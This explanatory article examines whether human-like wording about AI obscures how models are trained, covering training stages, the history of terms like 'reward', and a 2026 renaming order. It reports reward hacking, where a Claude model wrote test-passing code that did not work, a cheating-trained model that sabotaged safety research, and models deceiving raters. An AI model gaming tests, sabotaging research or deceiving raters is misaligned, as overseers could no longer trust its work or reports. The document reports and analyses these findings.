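# Does human-like language about AI hide how models are trained?

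## How chatbots are trained and what counts as human-like description

"The model decided to cheat on the test" is an example of anthropomorphic language, wording that gives a machine human traits such as thought, feeling, intention or independent action. Newspapers and the companies that build chatbots both publish sentences like this. Critics object that such wording hides how training data, scoring rules and company decisions shape a chatbot's behaviour. Others answer that a purely mechanical account leaves out much of what large models do and predicts their behaviour badly. Both sides rely on facts about how companies train these systems, and the disputed words are hard to assess without those facts.

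*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a test in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly tight time limit. Its first version was correct but too slow. The model then wrote that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and it produced code that exploited that property. The new code passed the tests but did not work for lists of numbers in general.

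A mechanistic description explains a system by its parts, data, objective and update rule, without mental words. In mechanistic terms, a program with fixed numerical settings received a task and a record of failed attempts, and it returned code that passed the tests. Earlier training had made such code a likely continuation, and the people who wrote the tests had not included one that the shortcut would fail. An intentional description explains behaviour by beliefs, goals and choices, whether or not the system has a mind. In intentional terms, the model wanted to pass, believed that honest code would be too slow, noticed a gap in the tests and chose to use it. Both descriptions cover the same events, but only the mechanistic one includes the people who wrote the tests.

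### From text prediction to a chat assistant

A chatbot starts as a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training changes these weights. Before training begins, developers and data workers choose and prepare the text. They collect it from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

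In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average penalty. This process repeats for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers choose the text, the network's size and design, and the objective, but not what the network learns as the penalty falls.

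Continuing a text can require a network to model a good deal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some version of the multiplication algorithm. Continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, requires some model of what each of them knows and wants. They use "persona" for any character that a network can simulate in this way.

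Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it might continue with an answer or with more questions. Developers can get a rough assistant from it without more training by formatting the input as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant". Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment whose input began with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant was helpful, so the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

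Fine-tuning on examples builds this behaviour into the weights. Developers assemble pairs of prompts and good responses, often by paying people to write them, and train the model further until it produces similar responses. Whoever writes or selects the examples decides what counts as a good response. Developers can also train a model on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Some have done so with as few as 1,000 examples.

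Qualities such as politeness and safety are hard to demonstrate because no single answer is the correct polite or safe one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, gives this as one reason for following fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more or less likely according to the scores they receive. In the version that uses human ratings, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model produces several responses to a prompt and people compare them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. An algorithm uses the reward model's score, called the reward signal, to compute the change to the chatbot's weights, usually with a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.

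At this stage, the company chooses the prompts and the raters, and the raters choose between answers. The reward model then uses their choices to score many answers that no person rated. Sometimes another language model replaces the raters, which is cheaper but may introduce that model's own biases. Companies usually keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies, so a chatbot may reflect different choices from one month to the next.

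When a task has a checkable answer, developers can score a model's attempts with a program instead of relying on opinions. The developers of Mellum 2, a language model, did this. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in their training set allowed an unambiguous automatic check, so they didn't need to train a reward model whose errors might drown out the useful signal. Engineers choose the tasks and write the checks. However, reinforcement learning can only reshape attempts that a model already makes, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this phase of training.

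Graders produce the reward signal, and they can be people, reward models or automatic checks. A grader can score only what it checks. If code passes the tests without doing the job, it gets the same score as working code, and training makes the model more likely to write code like it. Output that scores highly without doing what the designers intended is usually called reward hacking. The Claude case above has the same structure, although it comes from an evaluation rather than a training run.

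### Chain of thought, system prompts and agents

Developers have recently improved models a lot by training them to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the extra steps answered "sugar cube". A model with them wrote a line-by-line reading of the riddle, listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compared them and gave the coffee bean as its answer. Developers decide whether to train models to write such text, and longer chains take more computing power when the model is used.

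A chain of thought reads like a person thinking aloud, but the model's answer does not always follow from it. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions.

The model's weights no longer change by the time a member of the public types a question, but the company running the product adds text and software around the model. It places a set of instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words, for instance to state what the assistant is for and what it should decline. The company also chooses how the software picks one token from the model's list of probabilities, and whether filters block certain inputs or outputs. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions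 about large language models*, attributes the familiar cautious "assistant voice" partly to such settings rather than to the model itself.

A refusal can therefore have several sources. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its developers trained some political censorship into the weights. In the official app, separate filters on the company's servers also interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. "The model refused" would describe both, though different people built them in different ways, and an outsider with the weights can change only the censorship trained into the model.

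The last layer turns a chatbot into an "agent". Agent software, or scaffolding, treats some of the model's output as commands to search the web, query a database or run code. It carries out each command, adds the result to the input and calls the model again until the task ends. Each call is still next-token prediction, as Lin stresses, but the loop can steer a long sequence of actions. Access to tools can improve results greatly. GeneGPT, a system that gives an older OpenAI model access to public genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Developers choose the tools and permissions, and the user usually sets the goal. In "The model decided to cheat on the test", the word "model" tends to refer to the weights, system prompt and scaffolding together.

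### Kinds of human-like wording

Researchers have classified anthropomorphic wording in several ways. For example, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) has four categories for descriptions of AI systems: as thinkers, as agents, as living things and as partners in communication. The dispute about training requires a slightly different classification because it also concerns what chatbots themselves write.

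Words for cognition, such as "understands", present the system as a thinker. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, note that words for mental failure do this too, since writing that a system "ignored" an instruction implies that it could have paid attention. They also list "reasoning" and "chain of thought", so technical terms aren't neutral either. Words for emotion attribute feelings to the system. An example would be writing that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro "panicked" while playing Pokémon. Marks and colleagues write more carefully that it sometimes "expresses panic".

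Other sentences contain no mental word but still make the system the actor. Bender and Inie's example is "the model creates realistic video", which leaves out the person who asked for the video and the company that trained the model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, observe that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" the verb casts ChatGPT as a speaker, and a reader may easily assume it intended to speak. The cheating sentence combines several of these effects. "Decided" is a word for cognition, "cheat" suggests a rule knowingly broken, and the model is the only actor mentioned.

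Some human-like language about chatbots comes from the chatbots' own first-person output rather than from journalists. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of expression in 395 outputs that somebody had described as human-like or harmful. One output, from Google's Gemini, reads "Yes, I absolutely experience qualia when I eat pizza!" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience).

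Describing a system in human terms is different from building it to seem human. Freire and colleagues use "anthropomorphism" only for the interpretation of a system as human-like. They use "anthropomorphic design" for giving a product human-like features, such as a name, a voice, emotional language or the pronoun "I". Different people are responsible for the description and the design, so an editor who can rewrite a headline about a chatbot can't change the chatbot's use of "I".

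Researchers disagree about how much of chatbots' human-like manner companies put in on purpose. Bender and Inie treat the chat window and the "I" as design choices that support an illusion. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short public version of the essay by Marks and colleagues, concedes that the company trains Claude to respond warmly, but maintains that human-like behaviour is the default after pretraining and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it. *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, suggests an intermediate explanation, that the usual ways of collecting human ratings ignore whether a friendly remark that suits a person also suits a machine. The human-like effect is also difficult to remove. The stock disclaimer "As an AI language model, I do not have personal opinions or biases" still uses "I" and makes the chatbot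 seem able to assess itself.

### The two arguments

The critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Mental words imply that a system has the matching capacities, or that it acts independently.
2. Its behaviour in fact comes from training and from choices that people made.
3. Readers accept the implication.
4. So readers misjudge what the system can do and who is responsible for what it does.

Bender and Inie defend something close to all four premises. The first is about what words mean, and someone could dispute it by treating "decided" as shorthand that misleads nobody. The third is a claim about readers, which only studies of readers can settle. The second looks the safest, given the stages above, but it is unclear how much it proves. One philosophical version of the argument concludes from a model's causal history that mental descriptions of it are mistaken. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski,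 Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this the etiological strategy and hold that it poses a real challenge but is not decisive. They would allow talk of a model's beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, but urge far more caution about consciousness. The critics' argument as numbered here does not depend on that debate, because it requires only that "the model decided" draws attention away from the people who wrote the tests.

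The opposing argument starts from the other kind of description.

1. Mechanistic descriptions name an objective and an update rule.
2. Nobody can read off from these what a large trained model will do.
3. Intentional descriptions sometimes predict its behaviour better.
4. So mechanistic descriptions alone understate what it does.

Lin supports the first half. He thinks "next-token predictor" is accurate but misleads when people take it for a complete account. But he does not go as far as the third premise. He would reserve words like belief and intention for carefully specified functional roles, and he considers "proto-minds" a misleading slogan too.

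The third premise has its strongest advocates at Anthropic. The company reports that after it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Nothing in the update rule mentions either. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would produce the trained output: a person who cheats unasked is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The same question gives a reason to expect that the effect will disappear when the prompts openly request the cheating, and Anthropic found that it did. (Predicting a system as if it had beliefs and desires is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance.)

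In Anthropic's work on emotion concepts, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the network activity that went with each one. On the adding-up task, the pattern for "desperate" grew stronger as attempts failed and weakened once the shortcut passed. When the researchers artificially strengthened that pattern across a set of similar tasks, the model took such shortcuts more often, sometimes while its chain of thought stayed calm and methodical. Strengthening the "calm" pattern made the shortcuts less frequent. Anthropic says the results don't show whether the model feels anything, but argues that "desperate" here describes something specific that plainer words would miss.

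A critic might answer that an activity pattern is part of the system, so the finding is a mechanistic description with an emotional label. Whether the first premise holds therefore depends on how broadly "mechanistic" is defined. Marks and colleagues, who are among the advocates, do not know how complete their account is. They also apply mental words only to the Assistant, the character in the dialogue, and call it fraught to apply them to the network that produces the character. By their standard, the cheating sentence should be about the Assistant rather than the network.

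The two conclusions are compatible. A newspaper reader who sees that a chatbot "decided" something may conclude that nobody at the company influenced the result. An engineer who thinks only in terms of objectives and update rules fails to foresee that training a model on shortcuts in code will change how it behaves elsewhere.

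## Where the mental vocabulary of AI came from

Most of the disputed words are decades older than chatbots. Researchers chose some for effect and took others from psychology, where they had already lost part of their ordinary meaning. Objections also began early, although the first critics were worried about different people being misled.

### "Artificial intelligence" and its rivals

In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves,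 and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. Their wording was often more careful than their title. They wrote "simulate", and they asked how to arrange "(hypothetical) neurons" to form concepts. The current term "neural network" omits the word "hypothetical".

Before John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, settled on "artificial intelligence", he had tried a plainer name. He and Claude Shannon were editing a volume called *Automata Studies*. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *John McCarthy* (2024), he was disappointed that most contributors wrote about the theory of automata (abstract machines that follow fixed rules) and only one or two about machine intelligence. A Los Angeles Times obituary, *John McCarthy, the father of artificial intelligence, dies at 84* (2011), gives a slightly different account, in which "automata studies"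 was so bland that few people understood it and McCarthy wanted something more provocative. He also avoided "cybernetics", the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, because it was associated with Norbert Wiener, whom he did not want to accept as a guru or have to argue with, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Dartmouth workshop*.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, concludes that the phrase "artificial intelligence" came from a search for funding and a distinctive brand rather than from scientific classification. The evidence is good for the brand but thinner for the funding motive, since every grant proposal needs a title and McCarthy also wanted a name that would stop people sending him the wrong papers. Sinha adds that Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, later called "intelligence" a suitcase word because it covers many unrelated processes,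 such as perception, planning and learning.

Other founders of the field disliked the name "artificial intelligence". Man Without Qualities' *Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post, reproduces a passage by Herbert Simon, whose group at RAND and Carnegie Mellon University preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes". Simon saw a problem with the second term because dictionaries also define "simulate" as to counterfeit or pretend. He expected "artificial intelligence" to stay and thought it might be easier "to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". "Complex information processing" never caught on, but it doesn't attribute any human ability to a machine, so someone who read that complex information processing had refused a person a loan would probably ask whose processing it was.

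### Reinforcement, reward, learning and agents

"Reinforcement" and "reward" came from animal laboratories. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever, and he timed their escapes over many trials. The times fell gradually, and he took this as a sign that the cats were not working out how the box opened. His law of effect, as he stated it in 1911, holds that responses followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected to the situation and so more likely to recur. He defined satisfaction by behaviour, as a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep.

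B. F. Skinner later removed even that trace of feeling. He defined a reinforcer as any event that made the behaviour before it more frequent, whatever the animal felt. Behaviourists valued the term "reinforcement" because it let them describe animals without mentioning minds, though it sounds psychological to most readers now. Alan Turing applied the idea to machines in 1950. He proposed a machine in which a reward signal would make the preceding events more likely to recur and a punishment signal would make them less likely. He noted that these definitions did not assume the machine had feelings.

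"Learning" and "agent" acquired similarly narrow definitions. The definitions below follow two standard textbooks, Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* for "learning" and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* for "agent".

| Word | Technical definition | Everyday meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | An event that makes the behaviour before it more frequent | Strengthening or support |
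| Reward | A number that a grader gives an output and that an algorithm uses to adjust the weights | Something a person wants and receives for doing well |
| Learning | Improvement at a task, on a chosen measure, with experience | Coming to know or understand something |
| Agent | Anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them | Someone who acts on their own intentions, or on behalf of a client |

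By these definitions, a spam filter learns if it sorts more messages correctly after processing more examples, and a thermostat can count as an agent. A specialist who writes "the agent learned to get more reward" may mean only that a program's score rose during training. Other readers will think of someone who found out how to get what they wanted. The specialist has used the words correctly, and defining them would prevent the misreading, but newspapers don't include the definitions.

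### What the early critics thought went wrong

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's remarks into questions. The program looked for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a template, so "It seems that you hate me" could produce "What makes you think I hate you". It had no information about hatred or about the person typing. In his 1966 article on the program, Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room.

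In Weizenbaum's view, the program's own output led users into the error, without any help from journalists or advertisements. In 1966 he expected a plain explanation of the program's rules to dispel the illusion. His secretary's reaction suggests this was optimistic, though perhaps nobody had explained the rules to her.

In his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the AI researcher Drew McDermott worried about colleagues who might call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. Bender and Inie quote him as saying that such a researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding. (Lisp, the main AI programming language at the time, generated names like this automatically.) Without a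 name that implies the conclusion, the programmer has to point to something the loop does to show that it understands.

McDermott called such labels wishful mnemonics. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program that he thought should have been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". Simon helped create the program, so the group that preferred a sober name for the field did not choose one for its own software.

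Researchers studying modern networks label behaviours, tests or patterns of activity after the network is built, rather than writing a loop called UNDERSTAND. McDermott's advice still applies to those labels. Anthropic's "desperate" pattern passes his test as a claim about behaviour, because strengthening it made the model take shortcuts more often, but readers may also take the label as a claim about feeling.

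In a 1985 lecture, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained that many colleagues did not realise how pernicious anthropomorphism was. ICLR Blogposts quotes his warning that the science suffered as well as the industry. He was mainly concerned about its effect on working programmers. A programmer who talks about one component "wanting" to talk to another starts to imagine being that component and living through events in order. The programmer then checks the design by following possible sequences of events, but there are far too many to follow, so he or she misses errors. Dijkstra wanted programmers to reason about the text of a program as they would about a formula, which covers every possible run at once.

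Dijkstra's warning about the metaphor may still be sound, but his alternative is much harder to apply to a large language model. The weights are not a text that a person wrote to meet a specification.

### Measuring the growth of human-like wording

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, found a way to measure such wording automatically. They rely on the fact that English speakers use "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things. Their software finds sentences that mention a technical object, such as a model, system or algorithm, and blanks out the mention. RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, then gives a probability for each word that could go in the blank. The score for the sentence is

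*A* = ln(*P*<sub>human</sub> / *P*<sub>non-human</sub>)

where *P*<sub>human</sub> is the total probability of pronouns such as "he" and "she", and *P*<sub>non-human</sub> is the total for "it" and "its".

One of the paper's examples is "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world." The subject is blanked out, and RoBERTa estimates how likely different pronouns are to fill the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it assigns probabilities of 0.05 to "he", 0.03 to "she" and 0.02 to "it". The human pronouns total 0.08, four times the probability of "it", so the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. A score above zero means that the rest of the sentence suits a person better than a thing. Most sentences about technical objects score well below zero. In a random sample of 300, the average was −3.28, which corresponds to "it" being about 27 times as likely as the human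 pronouns.

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to about 600,000 abstracts from computer science and statistics and found that the average score had risen since 2007. Papers about language models scored higher than other papers. News headlines about the research scored higher than the abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly over time.

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) simplified the measure by counting an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scores above zero. Among 158,847 computer-science papers that mention a system, network or model, they report that the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In 41,836 abstracts from the archive of the Association for Computational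 Linguistics (ACL), the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022.

The percentages for 2023 and 2024 are doubtful. In the same paper, the chart for this period has axis labels only from 12% to 30%, and none of the four reported values would fit. The caption ends the series in October 2024 instead of December. It also describes abstracts with more than one anthropomorphic sentence. That stricter count might explain lower values, but the ACL chart has the same caption and agrees with the text.

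The higher numbers are also suspect because Cheng and colleagues had found that computational linguistics was the most anthropomorphic of the ten largest categories they studied. It would be odd if 11% of its abstracts qualified as anthropomorphic in 2022 but 34% of abstracts across computer science did in January 2023, so the lower range on the chart looks more plausible. (Ibrahim and Cheng also mention growth of about 150% since 2007, whereas a rise from 5% to 11% would be 120%, but rounding could explain the difference.) Both the text and the charts show a rise, so that finding is more reliable than the percentages.

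Even if the percentages are right, some of the rise might not come from more human-like language about models. An abstract needs only one positive sentence to count, so abstracts that are longer or mention models more often would qualify more easily. "Train" and "prompt" are among the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, and they usually describe what researchers do to a model. "Learn" is another, although the two people who checked the original method by hand chose not to count learning patterns from data as anthropomorphic. Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples also include a sentence stating that large language models "don't actually think", so critics who deny that models think can add to the total.

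The method blanks out the system's name, so it cannot detect human-like language in the name itself, such as McDermott's UNDERSTAND. It works only in English. RoBERTa's training text was already full of human metaphors for machines, which is why Cheng and colleagues call their results a lower bound. The score also does not measure whether a reader believed the metaphor.

### Why the words persist

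Convenience explains much of this vocabulary. "Hallucination" is one word, while the literal version is something like "factually incorrect output that reads as confident". Bender and Inie recommend describing what people use a system for, so that a model is "good for" a task instead of "good at" it, though they concede that such phrasing may feel awkward at first. This works well for a translation tool but helps less with the coding example, where "the model cheated" becomes "the program returned code that passed the tests without doing the job".

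Human analogies have also given researchers useful ideas. Ibrahim and Cheng want the field to rely less on these analogies, but credit them with helping to produce instruction-tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions) and chain-of-thought prompting. For chain-of-thought prompting, researchers told models to think step by step, as a teacher might tell a pupil, and the results improved. Ibrahim and Cheng report one explanation that has little to do with thinking, which is that the phrase may steer a model towards patterns in its training text where people wrote out their solutions. They also argue that the analogy made other methods easy to overlook, such as passing a model's internal numerical state to the next step without turning it into words.

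The design of the products also encourages this vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues describe a double bind in which human metaphors create misconceptions, but companies build chatbots in a way that means people often get better results by writing to them as they would to a person.

Bender and Inie put more weight on marketing, and they accuse the media of letting companies set the terms of the debate. Companies gain from a word like "reasoning", but in the ACL archive, the topics with the highest rates of anthropomorphic abstracts include ethics and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Researchers in those areas have little to sell, although the measure may also count some sentences in which they deny that models have human traits. Terms can also spread with little scrutiny. ICLR Blogposts traces the use of "sycophancy" for models that flatter their users to a blog post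 by the head of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

### The attempt to rename AI "super intelligence"

In 2026, for the first time on any scale, a government tried to rename the field. Donald Trump, the US president, had told an AI summit in July 2025 that he could not stand the word "artificial" and had suggested "genius" instead (The Daily Beast, *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*). In September 2026 he told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). A week later, on 29 September, he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

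The Hindustan Times published the order's full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not in statutes. Its stated reason is that current systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. That is hard to reconcile with the 1955 proposal, which already aimed for machines that would use language and improve themselves. The Hindustan Times gives another motive, improving the public's increasingly negative view of the technology.

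For now, the order defines "super intelligence" as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, so the new name covers the same systems as the old one. The existing legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which could include a film recommender. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition that reflects the capabilities the order describes. McDermott objected to naming a program after an ability before anyone had demonstrated it, and the order similarly adopted a name before settling its definition.

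A common objection to calling existing AI products "Super Intelligence" is that the term already has another meaning. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*, a Greek report that draws on the Associated Press, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence: an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warns that the two meanings could be confused. Some members of Congress have proposed a law against building superintelligence, and that law would be difficult to discuss if the word also covered every existing product.

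In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, the ethicist Simon Coghlan objects that the name exaggerates what current AI can do, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls it "just marketing". Rapid improvement might justify the name for the strongest models, but not for a film recommender. Sinha rejects both names, arguing that each encourages people to compare software with human minds and so distorts law and policy. The change also removes "artificial", which can suggest a fake, as Trump complained, but is the only word in the old name that indicates people made the technology.

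Elon Musk responded by announcing that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, while Sam Altman ruled out a new name for OpenAI, according to InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (2026). The White House cannot legally impose the change on private firms, but in October Trump called anyone who kept using the old term an "enemy". He later threatened to ban the term from "all relevant documents", according to Newsbeast's *«Θα απαγορεύσουμε επίσημα τον όρο “Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη”»*. By then the change had reached PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical research, and scientists were objecting.

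## What "reward" means in reinforcement learning, and whether models seek it

In reinforcement learning, a reward is only a score, but the everyday word suggests a treat that the model receives and wants. Two essays from 2022 argued that nothing in the training procedure matches this everyday meaning. They were largely right about the procedure, but a large model can still learn to aim for whatever its grader scores highly. A study from July 2026 measured how strongly some models do this.

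### How a score changes the weights

Developers usually train chatbots with some form of policy gradient. The "policy" is the model itself, regarded as a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. Lecture slides from MIT state the aim as finding the weights that make the expected total reward as high as possible. In its most basic form, the method samples one answer, scores it and changes the weights as follows:

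θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + α (*R* − *b*) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)

- θ stands for the model's weights before the update, and θ<sub>new</sub> for the weights after it.
- *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer that the program sampled.
- π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that answer after that prompt.
- ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the gradient. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the logarithm of that probability rises as the weight rises.
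- *R* is the reward, the grader's score for the answer.
- *b* is the baseline, the score that counts as neutral. Developers often use the average score for answers to the same prompt.
- α is the step size, which scales every change.

Moving the weights along the gradient makes the sampled answer more likely. The factor (*R* − *b*) sets how far to move them. If the answer scored below the baseline, the factor is negative and the answer becomes less likely.

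Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B. It has one adjustable number for each, *z*<sub>A</sub> and *z*<sub>B</sub>, and the probability of A is the softmax exp(*z*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>B</sub>)). Both numbers start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 0.5. The grader scores A as 1 and B as 0. The baseline is 0.5 and the step size is 1.

The program samples A. The gradient is 0.5 for *z*<sub>A</sub> (1 minus A's probability) and −0.5 for *z*<sub>B</sub> (minus B's probability). Multiplying by *R* − *b*, which is 0.5, moves *z*<sub>A</sub> to 0.25 and *z*<sub>B</sub> to −0.25, and A's probability rises to about 0.62. If the program samples A again, the gradient is only 0.38 and −0.38, because A was already more likely. *z*<sub>A</sub> and *z*<sub>B</sub> move to about 0.44 and −0.44, and A's probability rises to about 0.71.

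If the program had sampled B first, B's score of 0 would have been 0.5 below the baseline, and the update would have made B less likely. A's probability would again have come out at about 0.62, and the weights would be the same as when A was sampled and scored 1. If every answer scored 1,000 and the baseline was also 1,000, the weights would not change, whereas a dog that gets a biscuit whatever it does still gets food.

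Reward also differs from a treat in its timing. The model produces its answer from the prompt and the tokens it has already written, without access to the score. The grader then scores the finished answer, and the training program puts the score into the formula. The next time the model runs, it has slightly different weights but no record of the score. A real chatbot has billions of weights, and training programs add refinements such as a cap on the size of each change, but they still use the score in this way.

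### The case against the word "reward"

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected to the assumption, common among people who worry about advanced AI, that a sufficiently clever system trained by reinforcement learning will try to get as much reward as possible. He defined a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

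Turner's main example is a person eating pizza. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever led to the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or the movement that lifts the slice. Thoughts about reward become stronger only if the person was having them. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" and imagining someone who presses a cognition-updater button whenever an AI system puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action. If the system later learns what the button does, it seems obvious that it will try to press a "reward button", but it is hard to see why it would press a "cognition-updater button", since its training has strengthened only tidying up.

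Training favours models that score highly, but Turner argues that this does not necessarily produce models that want high scores. He compares it to evolution, which favoured animals that passed on their genes but did not produce animals with that goal. Training also favours anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent earns reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object in sight, training favours reaching red objects just as much. Turner accepts that reward could become a goal, but thinks it would probably be a secondary one, as he thinks it is in people.

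Five months later, Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) made the point more plainly. People often explain reinforcement learning with a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting, likes the biscuit and learns to sit for more. Ringer instead imagines asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually there will be dogs that sit on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. The comparison isn't exact, since a policy gradient adjusts one set of weights rather than choosing among many animals, but it explains the behaviour without assuming that the learner receives a reward.

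Ringer then rewrites a familiar warning that chatbots will deceive the people who rate them in order to get more reward. In the simplest version, raters sometimes approve of an answer that they would reject if they knew more, and training makes such answers more likely. Deceptive answers can become common this way even if the model has no wish for approval. Ringer also allows that training could happen to produce a model with an internal goal that usually goes along with the score, and that deception could serve that goal.

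Turner objects to the word "reward" because it suggests the wrong goal, but neither essay is an attack on mental words in general. He writes freely about what an agent values and considers, and he admits that changes to a network's weights may not translate neatly into English. The "cognition-updater" is close to Skinner's idea of a reinforcer.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Ringer illustrates the argument with an experiment on CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

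Ringer's explanation was at first that the agent wanted the coin during training but wanted to go right in the new levels. A simpler explanation, based on the update rule, is that every successful run to the coin in training was also a run to the right, so the same scores strengthened both behaviors and nothing in training could separate them.

*CoinRun* (2023), a replication, suggests that the coin mattered little. Its agent, trained on 100,000 levels, reached the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves reached it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent had the coin in view behind it but kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

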